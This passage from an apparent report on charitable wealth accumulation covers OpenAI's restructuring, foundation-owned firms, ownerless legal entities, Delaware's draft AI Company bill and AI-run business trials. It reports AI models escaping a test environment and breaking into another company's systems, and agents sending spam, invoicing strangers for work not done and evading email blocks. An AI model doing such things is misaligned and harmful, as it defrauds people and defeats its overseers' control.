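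The nonprofit also gave up some of its authority over how the business was managed. It now chooses the directors and has a say on safety, but on other matters, such as lobbying, the directors may weigh the mission against profit. Not For Private Gain still judged the outcome much better than the first proposal, which would have left the nonprofit with no control and a stake reportedly worth about $30 billion.

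OpenAI replies that the company needed ordinary shares to raise capital and keep its staff, and that the foundation could become the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. OpenAI's earlier *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the company's critics of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable commitment. OpenAI also points out that independent financial advisers counseled the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. The argument about capital is partly persuasive, since the right to profits above a cap is worth nothing if profits never reach the cap. The board's approval is weaker evidence because seven of its eight members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board after the deal.

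### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, sued for breach of charitable trust. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion into the foundation, according to Michigan Public (2026), and asked the court to remove Altman and undo the for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his gifts came with no conditions, so there was no trust to enforce.

The court never settled that question. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and the judge dismissed his claims (Fortune, 2026). Musk had argued that he did not know of a completed breach until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, the Daily Journal reported. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

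Like the latest tithing case against the Mormon church, this one depended on the time limit for suing. But when an organization changes gradually, a plaintiff who sues early may have little harm to show.

### What the foundation has done since

At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation had $167 billion, more than any other US charity, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That included $26.8 billion for rights to more shares, which appear to be the warrant. The foundation granted about $41 million that year, or 0.02 percent of its year-end assets. However, it had received its stake only in October.

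Spending has since grown. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported that by early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. The approved amount is about 0.6 percent of its assets. The 5 percent rule would require around $8 billion a year, but it does not apply because the OpenAI Foundation does not count as a private foundation. The foundation has promised $25 billion, with no deadline, for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Spending that much would take 25 years at $1 billion a year.

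A slow start can have innocent reasons. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and shares in an unlisted company are harder to sell than an ordinary portfolio. But the foundation could borrow against the shares or sell some to private investors. OpenAI's leaders also expect the technology to transform society within years, which is a reason not to wait.

The foundation's other task is to supervise the company. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at Musk's trial that the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases. But in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that it was not known whether the committee had any part in the decisions leading up to the incident, and found no public sign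 that the foundation had staff to oversee the company. The OpenAI Foundation announced that month that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had joined its board. If he stays off the company's board, he would meet the requirement for a second separate director.

### When conversion puts idle wealth to use

In the contested conversions, the charity ended up with far more than the first figure:

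| Conversion | First figure | Charity's initial result |
|---|---|---|
| Health Net | $108 million | About $350 million |
| Blue Cross of California | $100 million | $3.2 billion |
| OpenAI | About $30 billion, reportedly | About $130 billion and a warrant |

Part of OpenAI's increase came from the company's rising value, but the nonprofit's share also rose, from somewhere between 9 and 19 percent to 26 percent. These cases are well known because people fought over them, so they may not be typical, and the Nevada case suggests what can happen when nobody checks the price.

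Of these conversions, Blue Cross's did the most to put idle assets to use. An outsider checked the price against a market value, and a consortium of search firms helped choose the California Endowment's board, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). Money the insurer had held began to fund grants. Health Net's original plan would have given most of the gain to its managers. OpenAI's restructuring falls between the two. It gave a nonprofit that began 2025 with about $14 million on hand far more to spend, but it removed the limit on what employees and investors can earn, at a price that outsiders still cannot check.

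## Companies owned by foundations, such as Novo Nordisk and Bosch

Charitable foundations control some of Europe's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. These foundations collect dividends like any other shareholder, but they have no owners who could demand the money. Founders usually create them late in life to keep their companies independent.

These companies offer a good test of the claim that control without owners leads to waste. Carlsberg, which a foundation controls, competes with brewers that have owners, and anyone can compare its profits with theirs. Danish foundation-owned companies also pay the same taxes as other companies, so they have no exemption that could hide inefficiency. It is hard to tell whether a university wastes money, because most of what it produces has no market price.

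Foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, although in theory companies owned this way should do badly. As Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) explain in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, a foundation's directors generally choose their own successors, and no takeover or shareholder vote can remove them. They earn a fixed fee that averages about $13,600 a year, a third of what directors of listed Danish companies get. Foundation ownership is rare outside Denmark. Steen Thomsen very roughly estimates that 2,500 foundations control 4,300 companies worldwide, or 0.002 percent of all companies.

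### How Novo Nordisk and Bosch separate votes from money

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a holding company, Novo Holdings, which has 28.1 percent of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77.3 percent of the votes, according to Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025*. Novo Holdings owns all of Novo Nordisk's A shares, each of which carries ten times as many votes as a B share. By these figures, the A shares make up about 24 percent of the capital. The foundation's charter forbids it to sell them, according to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*. OpenAI's foundation also owns about a quarter of the company it controls, but its control comes from a special right to appoint directors.

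Bosch, a German engineering group, has no shares on the stock market. A charitable foundation, Robert Bosch Stiftung, holds about 94 percent of the capital and is funded by Bosch's dividends, but it cannot vote to raise them because it has transferred its votes to a separate trust, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand. The trust has about 93 percent of the votes, according to Bosch, and is charged with protecting the company's long-term existence and financial independence. The founder's family has most of the remaining votes through a stake of only 0.001 percent, having given up most of its shares (Robert Bosch Stiftung, 2020).

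### Profits, risk and growth

Early studies found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark were about as profitable as others. From 1995 to 2002, they earned 14.5 percent a year on shareholders' equity, compared with 12.4 percent for family companies and 9.1 percent for companies with many small shareholders. From 2003 to 2008, foundation-owned companies earned 11.1 percent and listed companies earned 12.7 percent. Hansmann and Thomsen report that none of these differences was statistically significant.

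Those studies covered mainly large companies. Børsting, Kühn and colleagues (2014), in *The Performance of Danish Foundation-Owned Companies*, used accounts from 2000 to 2012 for almost all Danish foundation-owned companies outside finance. "Large" here means total assets above 1.4 billion kroner:

| Average | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets, all | 1.9% | 3.0% |
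| Return on assets, large | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Return on assets, small | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| Yearly sales growth | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| Debt for each krone of equity | 1.7 kroner | 2.9 kroner |
| Typical variation in return on assets | 5.9 points | 7.6 points |

The small companies did much worse than their rivals, as the theory predicts. The large ones did better, though their advantage was only weakly significant after adjustments for size, debt and industry. Foundation-owned companies also took less risk, and once Børsting and colleagues adjusted for risk, their returns did not differ significantly from those of other companies.

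Foundation ownership may slow a company's growth. If the foundation wants to keep control, the company cannot sell many new shares, so it may have to pass up good investments. This can even make the company look more profitable. Suppose capital costs 6 percent, and the company could put $100 million into a project that earns 15 percent and another $100 million into one that earns 8 percent. If it can afford only the first project, it earns 15 percent and makes $9 million after paying for capital. With both projects, its return falls to 11.5 percent, but it makes $11 million after paying for capital.

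The most favorable results come from *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, a draft by Schröder and Thomsen (2025) that compares listed foundation-owned companies around the world with others of similar size in the same industry. Between 2001 and 2020, the foundation-owned companies earned 12.1 percent on their assets before interest, tax and depreciation, compared with 10 percent for the others. Share prices also responded better to acquisitions announced by foundation-owned companies. One would not expect this if managers were using idle cash just to make their companies bigger.

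Foundations that own companies, including the one that owns Novo Nordisk, helped pay for both studies. That is a reason for some caution, although Børsting and colleagues did report the poor results of small companies.

### Whether founders give away companies that are already strong

Foundation-owned companies last longer than others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 of them from 2003 to 2012 and estimated that 30 percent survive past age 40, compared with 10 percent of other companies. But the study counts a takeover as a failure to survive, so a foundation that refuses every offer raises the survival rate even if a buyer would have run the company better. Foundation-owned companies were also no less likely to disappear than family companies of similar size and profitability.

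Selection explains part of the gap. A founder might typically hand over a company when it is about 30 years old, so one that fails before then never becomes foundation-owned. But even among companies that lasted 30 years, 80 percent of those without foundation owners were gone by 60, compared with 30 percent of the foundation-owned ones. The foundation-owned companies may simply have been stronger at 30.

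Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that a strong start could explain the companies' good results, because the foundations in their sample had typically been in control for more than 50 years. Schröder and Thomsen cite research in which unusual profits faded within about five years, but a famous brand can last much longer. Foreign buyers also bias the comparison, because they often acquire the most profitable Danish companies and take them off the stock exchange. Foundations seldom sell, so their best companies stay in the comparison while some of the best companies with other owners drop out.

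In 1988, a Danish law let savings associations become banks controlled by foundations. This was close to a test of foundation ownership in which nobody chose a strong company to give away. Seventeen associations converted, and only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, partly because their foundations had supervised them badly. Banks differ from brewers in many ways, but this record suggests that foundation ownership alone does not make a company strong.

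The law had also required the banks' own directors to fill most of the seats on the foundations' boards, so most of the people meant to supervise each bank were also running it. Denmark dropped the requirement in 2011.

### Managerial distance

Hansmann and Thomsen think this kind of overlap matters a great deal. In an earlier version of their study, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, they called the separation between a foundation's board and the company's management "managerial distance". They argued that foundation directors at such a distance see the company much as an outside owner would.

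They scored 110 Danish companies from 0 to 5, with one point for each of these features:

- no more than two of the company's directors sit on the foundation's board
- the company has other shareholders, whether or not its shares are listed (listing counts as a separate feature, but a company can score only one of the two)
- the foundation controls more than one company
- the foundation has its own office
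- its charter includes a general charitable purpose

Companies that scored 0 earned an average of 3.3 percent on their assets between 2003 and 2008, and those that scored 5 earned 12.6 percent. After adjustments for size, age, industry and year, each additional point was associated with a return 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average return of 5 percent.

Profitable companies may also find it easier to list their shares or pay for a separate office, so high profits could lead to a high score rather than result from it. Hansmann and Thomsen found that a company's score in 1998 predicted its later profits, while higher profits in 1998 did not predict a higher score later. That supports their view, although one year's profits are a noisy measure. The effect almost vanished when they looked only at changes within each company, but the scores changed so little over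 the period that this test could hardly have detected it.

Returns were highest, at 9.4 percent, where people from the company held some seats on the foundation's board but no more than a quarter. They were 3.5 percent where separation was complete and such people held no seats, and 4 percent where they held all of them. A foundation's board probably needs someone who knows the company well. Companies that scored higher on separation also replaced their chief executives more often, apparently most of all when profits were low, which is one way separation could improve results.

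### How the foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board

Novo Nordisk became one of Europe's most valuable companies with its weight-loss drugs, then lost market share to Eli Lilly and to cheaper copies. In November 2025, after the company missed analysts' estimates and lowered its forecasts, the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to overhaul the company's board. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company, according to Particle News' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*.

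Other big investors objected. The California teachers' pension fund voted against the new directors, and the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained, as the shareholder advisory firm ISS had recommended. Even if every shareholder except the foundation had voted no, they would have been outvoted, because they hold about 72 percent of the capital but only 23 percent of the votes.

The case for the foundation is that a controlling owner should act when a company is losing its market. If control had been spread among thousands of small shareholders, someone would first have had to organize a campaign. The foundation also had a lot to lose, since its grants depend on Novo Holdings' results. The sharpest criticism is that nobody can vote out the foundation's board if it is wrong.

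Sørensen's two roles also reduce the distance between the foundation and the company. One shared director would not lower Novo Nordisk's score on Hansmann and Thomsen's scale, but a shared chair probably has more influence than an ordinary director. It is too early to judge the results. Fierce Biotech's *Novo Holdings sees assets shrink by a 3rd* (2026) reported that the share price fell another 24 percent in early 2026 after a new drug failed to beat Eli Lilly's in a trial. That trial was presumably planned under the old board.

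Bosch has recently cut jobs too, so having no outside shareholders does not guarantee that employees keep their jobs. Foundation-owned companies may still be slower to dismiss people. Draheim and Franke found in *Foundation owned firms* (2017) that German ones use more labor than similar companies. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies cut fewer jobs after the 2008 crisis, though that result was statistically weak.

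### What takes the place of owners

Competition probably supplies much of the pressure on managers that would otherwise come from profit-seeking owners. Danish foundation-owned companies sell more of their products abroad than other Danish companies, so they cannot rely on a sheltered home market. Lenders are a less likely source of pressure because these companies borrow relatively little.

The evidence on whether minority shareholders improve returns is mixed. In Hansmann and Thomsen's data, companies with listed shares earned 10.6 percent on their assets, while the rest earned 4.2 percent. A share price shows directors publicly how investors judge their work, even if they can ignore it. But when Schröder and Thomsen compared foundation-owned companies of similar size in the same industries, they found that the listed ones earned about 3.4 percentage points less than the unlisted ones.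 At Novo Nordisk, minority shareholders could protest but could not block the foundation.

A founder's charter may motivate directors who see themselves as heirs to a successful business. Hansmann and Thomsen could not test this explanation directly, but they favor it, partly because the converted savings banks had no admired founder and did badly.

As Hansmann and Thomsen described Danish law in 2018, the state supervisor checks that foundations obey the law and their own charters, but it cannot intervene in business decisions. It can replace directors only for gross violations, which do not include inefficiency or low profits. Private parties generally cannot sue over mismanagement. Foundations must publish audited accounts that disclose deals with insiders, which makes looting harder to hide. Since a reform that followed a 2012 report, a foundation must also explain the overlap if most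 of its directors sit on the company's board.

### What happens to the dividends

A foundation can hoard money even if the company it owns is well run. Studies of profits and survival show whether the company wastes money, but not whether the foundation gives away the dividends it receives. Danish law does not require these foundations to give anything to charity. Most of their charters provide for donations but let the board decide the amount. The foundation that owns Hempel, for example, must first support the business and may give to charity only from what remains.

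Danish foundations can keep both their companies and their income. In the United States, private foundations must meet the 5 percent payout rule, and tax law since 1969 has generally barred them from holding more than 20 percent of a company's votes.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's wealth doesn't reliably show how much it could spend, because much of that wealth is in shares the foundation must keep, and their price can swing widely. Novo Holdings' assets fell by 34 percent in 2025, mainly because Novo Nordisk's share price dropped, according to BioSpace's *Novo Holdings' assets fell 34% in 2025 as its namesake drugmaker struggled*.

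It makes more sense to look at the money the foundation is free to use. In 2025 Novo Holdings received 15.4 billion kroner from the companies it controls, and it also has an investment portfolio of 238 billion kroner outside them. The foundation could give away all of that income and 5 percent of the portfolio, about 27 billion kroner a year, without selling any shares in Novo Nordisk. Novo Holdings (2026) reported that the portfolio has returned 8.9 percent a year over ten years at constant exchange rates, so at that pace it would keep growing.

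The Novo Nordisk Foundation has a reason to hold a large reserve, because so much of its income depends on one drugmaker. In 2025, Novo Holdings received less cash because Novo Nordisk suspended its share buybacks, and a reserve lets the foundation keep funding research through such years. But the foundation's board sets the reserve's size, and neither Novo Nordisk's competitors nor its minority shareholders have any reason to press for more grants.

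## Companies without members and trusts without beneficiaries

The foundations that control Novo Nordisk and Bosch have no owners, but people sit on their boards. Some legal scholars think US law already allows an organization with neither owners nor a board, in which software decides what happens to the money. The organization could be a company whose members have left or, less directly, a trust with no beneficiaries. Delaware is considering a new kind of company that software would manage but that would need an owner.

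### A company whose only member leaves

Many small American businesses are limited liability companies (LLCs). An LLC's owners, called members, are not personally liable for its debts. They adopt an operating agreement, a private contract that state law allows to settle almost everything about how the company works. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, argues that this freedom lets software run a company that nobody controls from inside. The method has four steps:

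1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She transfers to the company any equipment the software runs on and any rights in its code.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The company can still own property, sign contracts and go to court. The software is not a legal person, but its decisions bind a company that is one. The software needn't be very capable. One of Bayern's examples is an online service that brokers cloud storage. The software would still need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that doesn't respond to a lawsuit loses by default.

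The fourth step, the founder's withdrawal, matters most for the money, because a founder who stayed on as the only member could normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the profits. But the founder may remain a residual claimant even after withdrawing. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, a member who leaves loses her say in management but keeps her right to distributions, so the founder would have to give up that right too.

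### Whether the law would dissolve it

The lawyer Matt Scherer objects that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member left. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", and Scherer argues that a company without members no longer fits the definition. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute describes situations in which a company continues without members.

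Rules on dissolution are a more serious obstacle than definitions, but they vary:

| Law | If an LLC has no members | Room for Bayern's method |
|---|---|---|
| New York | It dissolves, with some exceptions | The exceptions allow at least a temporary gap |
| Uniform act | It dissolves after 90 days | The operating agreement can change the period |
| Virginia | The statute sets no default time limit | An LLC can even begin without members |

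Legislators wrote some of these provisions for "shelf" companies, which a lawyer forms in advance and keeps until a client needs one. Bayern accepts that a shelf company differs from one that software runs for years. A court could therefore read the provisions narrowly.

Bayern also points out that a dissolved company continues to exist while it winds up its affairs, which may take years. During that time it can own and sell property and bring lawsuits, and people who aren't members can do the winding up. This is less useful for building up a fund, because a company that is winding up is supposed to pay its debts and distribute what is left.

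Scherer objects more broadly that the result is absurd and that judges would find a way to prevent it. Bayern answers with an example in which a company run by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors find out and sue. Bayern asks who has been wronged, and whether the seller should get the house back and also keep the money. This is a good argument against undoing the purchase, but a court could let the purchase stand and still order the company to wind up.

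Courts generally decide disputes about a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed. So if one state accepted companies without members, other states would probably have to deal with them too.

### Members who cannot interfere

A founder can keep a company from dissolving by making sure it always has members. For example, she can form two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then withdraw from both. Each company then has a member, but no person owns either. Corporate law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary, but Bayern notes that LLC statutes typically have no such rule.

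In another version, Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum to join the company. Any new decision needs the consent of 990 of them, but 20 have promised to vote no. As long as those 20 keep their promise, at most 980 can vote yes, so the software stays in charge.

A simpler version needs only four supporters of the project, who agree that nobody may overrule the software unless all four consent. This is less secure, because the four could later agree to divide the money among themselves. A court can also dissolve a deadlocked company if a member asks it to, though courts rarely do.

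Outsiders might not notice any of these arrangements, because LLCs generally don't have to publish their operating agreements. A promoter could name a false member in the company's filings. Ensign Peak's shell companies filed misleading forms for years before anyone connected them to the church.

### Trusts with a purpose but no beneficiaries

Bayern mentions trust law as another possible route. In an ordinary trust, a trustee holds property for the benefit of named people, who can sue if the trustee misuses it. Courts traditionally refused to uphold a private trust without beneficiaries, because nobody could enforce it. They made an exception for charitable trusts, which the attorney general can enforce.

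Many states now also allow purpose trusts, which pursue a purpose that need not be charitable. Under the Uniform Trust Code's general provision, the trust document can name someone to enforce the trust, and if it doesn't, a court can appoint someone. That provision limits the trust to 21 years, but Delaware and some other states let purpose trusts continue indefinitely.

Under the Uniform Trust Code, if a court finds that a purpose trust holds more than its purpose requires, the surplus goes back to the person who created the trust, or to her heirs, unless the trust document directs otherwise. Those people have a reason to challenge hoarding, while a nonprofit's donors usually don't.

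A trustee must be a person or an organization, so software cannot be one. The trust document could perhaps require a human trustee to follow the software's decisions, but the trustee would still have legal duties, and whoever enforces the trust could take her to court.

The outdoor clothing company Patagonia is the best-known business controlled by a purpose trust. In September 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave away the company, which was worth about $3 billion. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting shares, which make up 2 percent of the total. A nonprofit called the Holdfast Collective received the other 98 percent, which carry no votes. Patagonia expected to pay Holdfast about $100 million a year in dividends, which Holdfast spends on environmental causes.

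Like Bosch, Patagonia gives the votes and most of the money to different entities. It shows that a purpose trust can control a large business, but the founding Chouinard family and its advisers oversee this trust, so people still decide how much profit to reinvest and how much to pay out. Holdfast is not a private foundation, so the 5 percent payout rule doesn't apply to it.

### Delaware's draft keeps an owner

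Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, announced in July 2025 that it would create a supervised test program for AI agents, according to Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025). A June 2026 draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, would create a legal form for the program, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would manage the company "without routine human supervision". The company could own property, sue and pursue any lawful purpose except banking, for profit or not.

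Each AIC must have exactly one member, who is entitled to its profits and to whatever remains when it closes. That makes the member a residual claimant. The member also chooses the AI agent, can change its training and abilities, and can dissolve the company at any time unless the operating agreement provides otherwise.

The member must put in enough cash to start the business and add more if the company runs short. Either the member or the AI agent can decide to pay out money, but only if the company stays adequately capitalized. Among other things, its assets must exceed its debts plus a minimum amount that Delaware's Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets.

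Suppose the minimum is $1 million. An AIC has $10 million in assets, including $4 million in cash, and owes $3 million. It could pay its member up to $3 million in cash if the remaining $7 million was enough for its business. A member who knowingly takes too much has to pay back the excess.

The draft does not require an AIC to distribute its profits, and the member could apparently make it hard to reverse a decision to save them. The draft lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change, and the list omits both the member's right to distributions while the company operates and her power to dissolve it at will. An agreement could therefore restrict both and make itself difficult to amend. But it could not change the rule that any money left over when the company closes goes to the member.

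The draft also blocks Bayern's fourth step. A member automatically loses membership if she dies or goes bankrupt, or if the member is an organization that dissolves. An AIC without a member dissolves at once, with no 90-day grace period, and the operating agreement cannot change this. A representative of the last member may then wind up the company. The draft doesn't specify who receives the remaining money if the member no longer exists, but it would presumably go to the member's heirs or successors.

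The test program also limits how long an AIC can accumulate money. Each test must end within 24 months, the program closes after 30 months, and the law expires after 36 months unless the legislature extends it. The Secretary of State can order an AIC to dissolve if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its member has broken the law or acted against the state's interests. The member can appeal to the program's committee, but the draft allows no further appeal. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the attorney general can also ask a court to dissolve an AIC that has too little capital or acts outside its stated purpose.

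### Whether the owner could itself be ownerless

An AIC's member can be a person or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. During the test, only organizations can apply, so a person would first have to form one. Under the draft, one AIC can't be the member of another, but the member doesn't need to have owners of its own.

A charity organized as a Delaware corporation could therefore apparently own an AIC, much as a foundation owns a brewer. The charity would be the AIC's residual claimant but would have none itself. A purpose trust might do the same through an LLC. People would still control the charity or the trust.

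If two LLCs own each other and follow instructions from software, as in Bayern's design, one could in principle apply to become the member of an AIC. The AIC would then have an owner on paper, but no person at any level would have a right to the money. A single LLC without members would be riskier, because Delaware law dissolves it unless a new member joins within 90 days or whatever period its operating agreement sets.

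The committee that runs the program would probably block such an application. Applicants must name a person as their contact, disclose the legal history of their key staff, and swear that they can shut down the AI agent. The committee can also add its own requirements, and nobody can appeal its decisions. These safeguards depend on officials asking who is behind an applicant, and they could disappear if AICs continued after the program ended. Spotlight Delaware reports that the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, wants to move the new form into permanent law if the tests go well. A rule that the chain of ownership must end in people would then matter much more.

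### The dispute over the bill

The bill was still a draft on November 19, 2026, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it needs three-fifths of the votes in each house because it imposes a tax and fees.

Supporters say that AI agents already do business and that a ban would not stop them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that giving an agent a company makes its actions traceable and gives injured people someone to sue. Otherwise, they write, the activity will move offshore, "beyond the reach of any court". Both have an interest in the plan. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing it, and Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee. Delaware also gets about a third of its revenue from company taxes and fees.

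Critics have focused on liability. The member of an adequately capitalized AIC would generally not have to pay for harm the company causes, unless the case involves fraud, willful lawbreaking, or business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers this protection too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

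On October 26, 2026, James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety assessments and the industry's role in the plan. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI programs. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter.

Secrecy is another concern, since Delaware's public records law would not cover what participants submit to the program. The state would have to publish a final report, but until then journalists and researchers might not be able to find out how much money an AIC held.

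### State laws against AI personhood

Between 2022 and 2024, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and features of the environment. These laws don't clearly prevent the arrangements Bayern describes, in which the company is the legal person and the software only directs it. Delaware has no such general ban. In April 2026 its governor signed a narrower law that bars AI agents from holding licenses as doctors or nurses, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Bill 191* (2026).

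A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would ban personhood for AI systems. It would also bar them from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager, which is the role Delaware's draft would give them.

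## What carries over to organizations run by AI

In an AI-run organization, AI systems make most of the operating decisions. Delaware's draft law would create companies of this kind, and several already exist as experiments. Most have lost money, so nobody has yet seen one decide what to do with a large surplus. Any prediction therefore depends on whether the causes of accumulation in nonprofits would also apply to AI-run organizations.

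### Experiments with AI-run shops

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, opened a San Francisco shop called Andon Market and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After about four months just under $62,000 was left, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. The shop had taken in about $25,000 from 800 products, while Luna's computing alone had cost about $26,000.

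The company's café in Stockholm is doing no better. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that it makes fewer than ten sales on most days and that the computing often costs at least as much as the café takes in. But AI agents have improved at simpler businesses. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), the first agent to run a vending machine for Andon Labs gave stock away and turned down good deals, but by the end of 2025 the best models could run one at a profit.

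Shorter tests have gone badly. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test that gave seven models $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing, sent 2,797 spam emails and invoiced strangers for $12,431, nearly all of it for work that one model had not done. Almost every agent chose to stay idle most of the time. Together they spent about $360 on transactions, so most of their $2,100 apparently went unspent.

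In a test that began on November 30, 2026, three leading models each ran five businesses for 77 hours with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent so little. A business selling funeral programs made two sales and lost $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Spending little is sensible for an agent that can't find customers. But the ranking also shows that an agent can do well by not spending if its overseers judge it by the money it has left, as a nonprofit can if its board measures success by the size of the endowment.

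None of these tests involved an ownerless organization. Andon Labs backs Andon Market, and it formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). It is also unclear how much Luna decides alone. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna writes that it makes most decisions without human input and takes problems to a human "Board". But a reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) wrote that people still have to approve any decision. The tests show that AI agents can be bad at selling and sometimes dishonest, but they show almost nothing about what an agent would do with money it didn't need.

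### Whether anyone is entitled to the surplus

If AI runs a business for shareholders, the shareholders can demand its profits as they would from human managers. Delaware's draft would give every AI company an owner. In that case the surplus goes to people, and the main worry is that a few of them will become extremely rich. Money would build up without an owner only if people put AI in charge of an organization that already has no owner, such as a foundation, or used a legal device such as a company whose members have left.

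Owners could still lose control in practice. If they depend on the AI for information, they may not know how much the company could pay out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee.

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that Delaware's plan would in practice give an AI agent the rights of a corporation. *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) points out that these include the right to spend money on elections. That right could make accumulation harder to stop, because a rich organization could use some of its savings to oppose limits on the rest. But the argument is weaker where a human owner can replace the agent, since the agent is then using rights that belong to the owner's company. Hoel and Aguirre want the law to require that AI systems be registered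 and controlled by people, and that courts be able to read how the systems reached their decisions.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), by contrast, argue that under present law, people and AIs would each have reason to disable the other first, and that letting AIs make contracts and hold property would reduce this danger. If they are right, it may be worth accepting that AIs hold some wealth. A payout rule could still apply to that wealth, since US foundations own their assets but must spend 5 percent of them a year.

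### Who decides when to spend

An AI could have less freedom over payouts than a university's board has, because a founder can write a payout duty into its instructions. Suppose an AI-run organization has $10 million in investments and covers its running costs from sales. The table shows what it would have after 50 years, in today's money:

| Return after inflation | No payout | 5% payout | Total paid out at 5% |
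|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $295 million | $27 million | $42 million |
| 4% | $71 million | $6 million | $20 million |

A 7 percent real return is optimistic, since US nonprofit endowments have typically earned much less. At a 4 percent return, the 5 percent payout slowly shrinks the fund.

The organization that pays nothing for 50 years could do more good later. At the 7 percent return, it could then pay out 5 percent a year, starting with nearly $15 million, while the other organization would pay about $1.3 million that year. But this benefits people only if it starts paying, and an ownerless organization may have nobody who can make it do so.

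An agent could also follow the wording of a payout rule while defeating its purpose. In Bottleneck Labs' test, email providers blocked one agent for sending too many messages, so it sent its demands for money as invoices. Similarly, an agent that has to pay out 5 percent might send the money to another organization under the same control. Private foundations can meet their own minimum by transferring money to a donor-advised fund. The agent's instructions should therefore count only money that reaches unrelated recipients, and should specify who may change the instructions.

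### What an AI could gain from savings

A manager may hoard to protect a salary, a job or a reputation. An AI has no salary, so that source of agency costs largely disappears, but it may have a different reason to acquire money. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argue that resources help with almost any goal, so a capable AI would tend to seek them. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Turner and colleagues, proves a related result. In certain simplified environments, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps more options open. The proof applies to ideal decision-makers with goals drawn at random, while developers train AI systems toward particular behavior, so it doesn't show that any real system would hoard.

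Wanting resources also doesn't mean never spending them, since money helps with most goals only when someone spends it. An AI told to prevent as many malaria deaths as possible this decade should spend quickly. But an AI told to make as much money as possible, or to do the most good over an unlimited future, may never reach a point where it should stop saving.

The time limit in the instructions may therefore matter more than any self-interest the AI has. An AI running an organization need not die or retire, so there is no natural time for a review, as there is when a university president's term ends. A founder could set a closing date, as Bill Gates did for his foundation.

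People who do business with the organization may also gain from its reserves. Andon Market's computing bill was larger than its sales. A company that sells computing gains when a customer has enough reserves to keep running at a loss, just as an adviser paid a percentage of assets gains when money stays in a donor-advised fund.

### Whether outsiders could check

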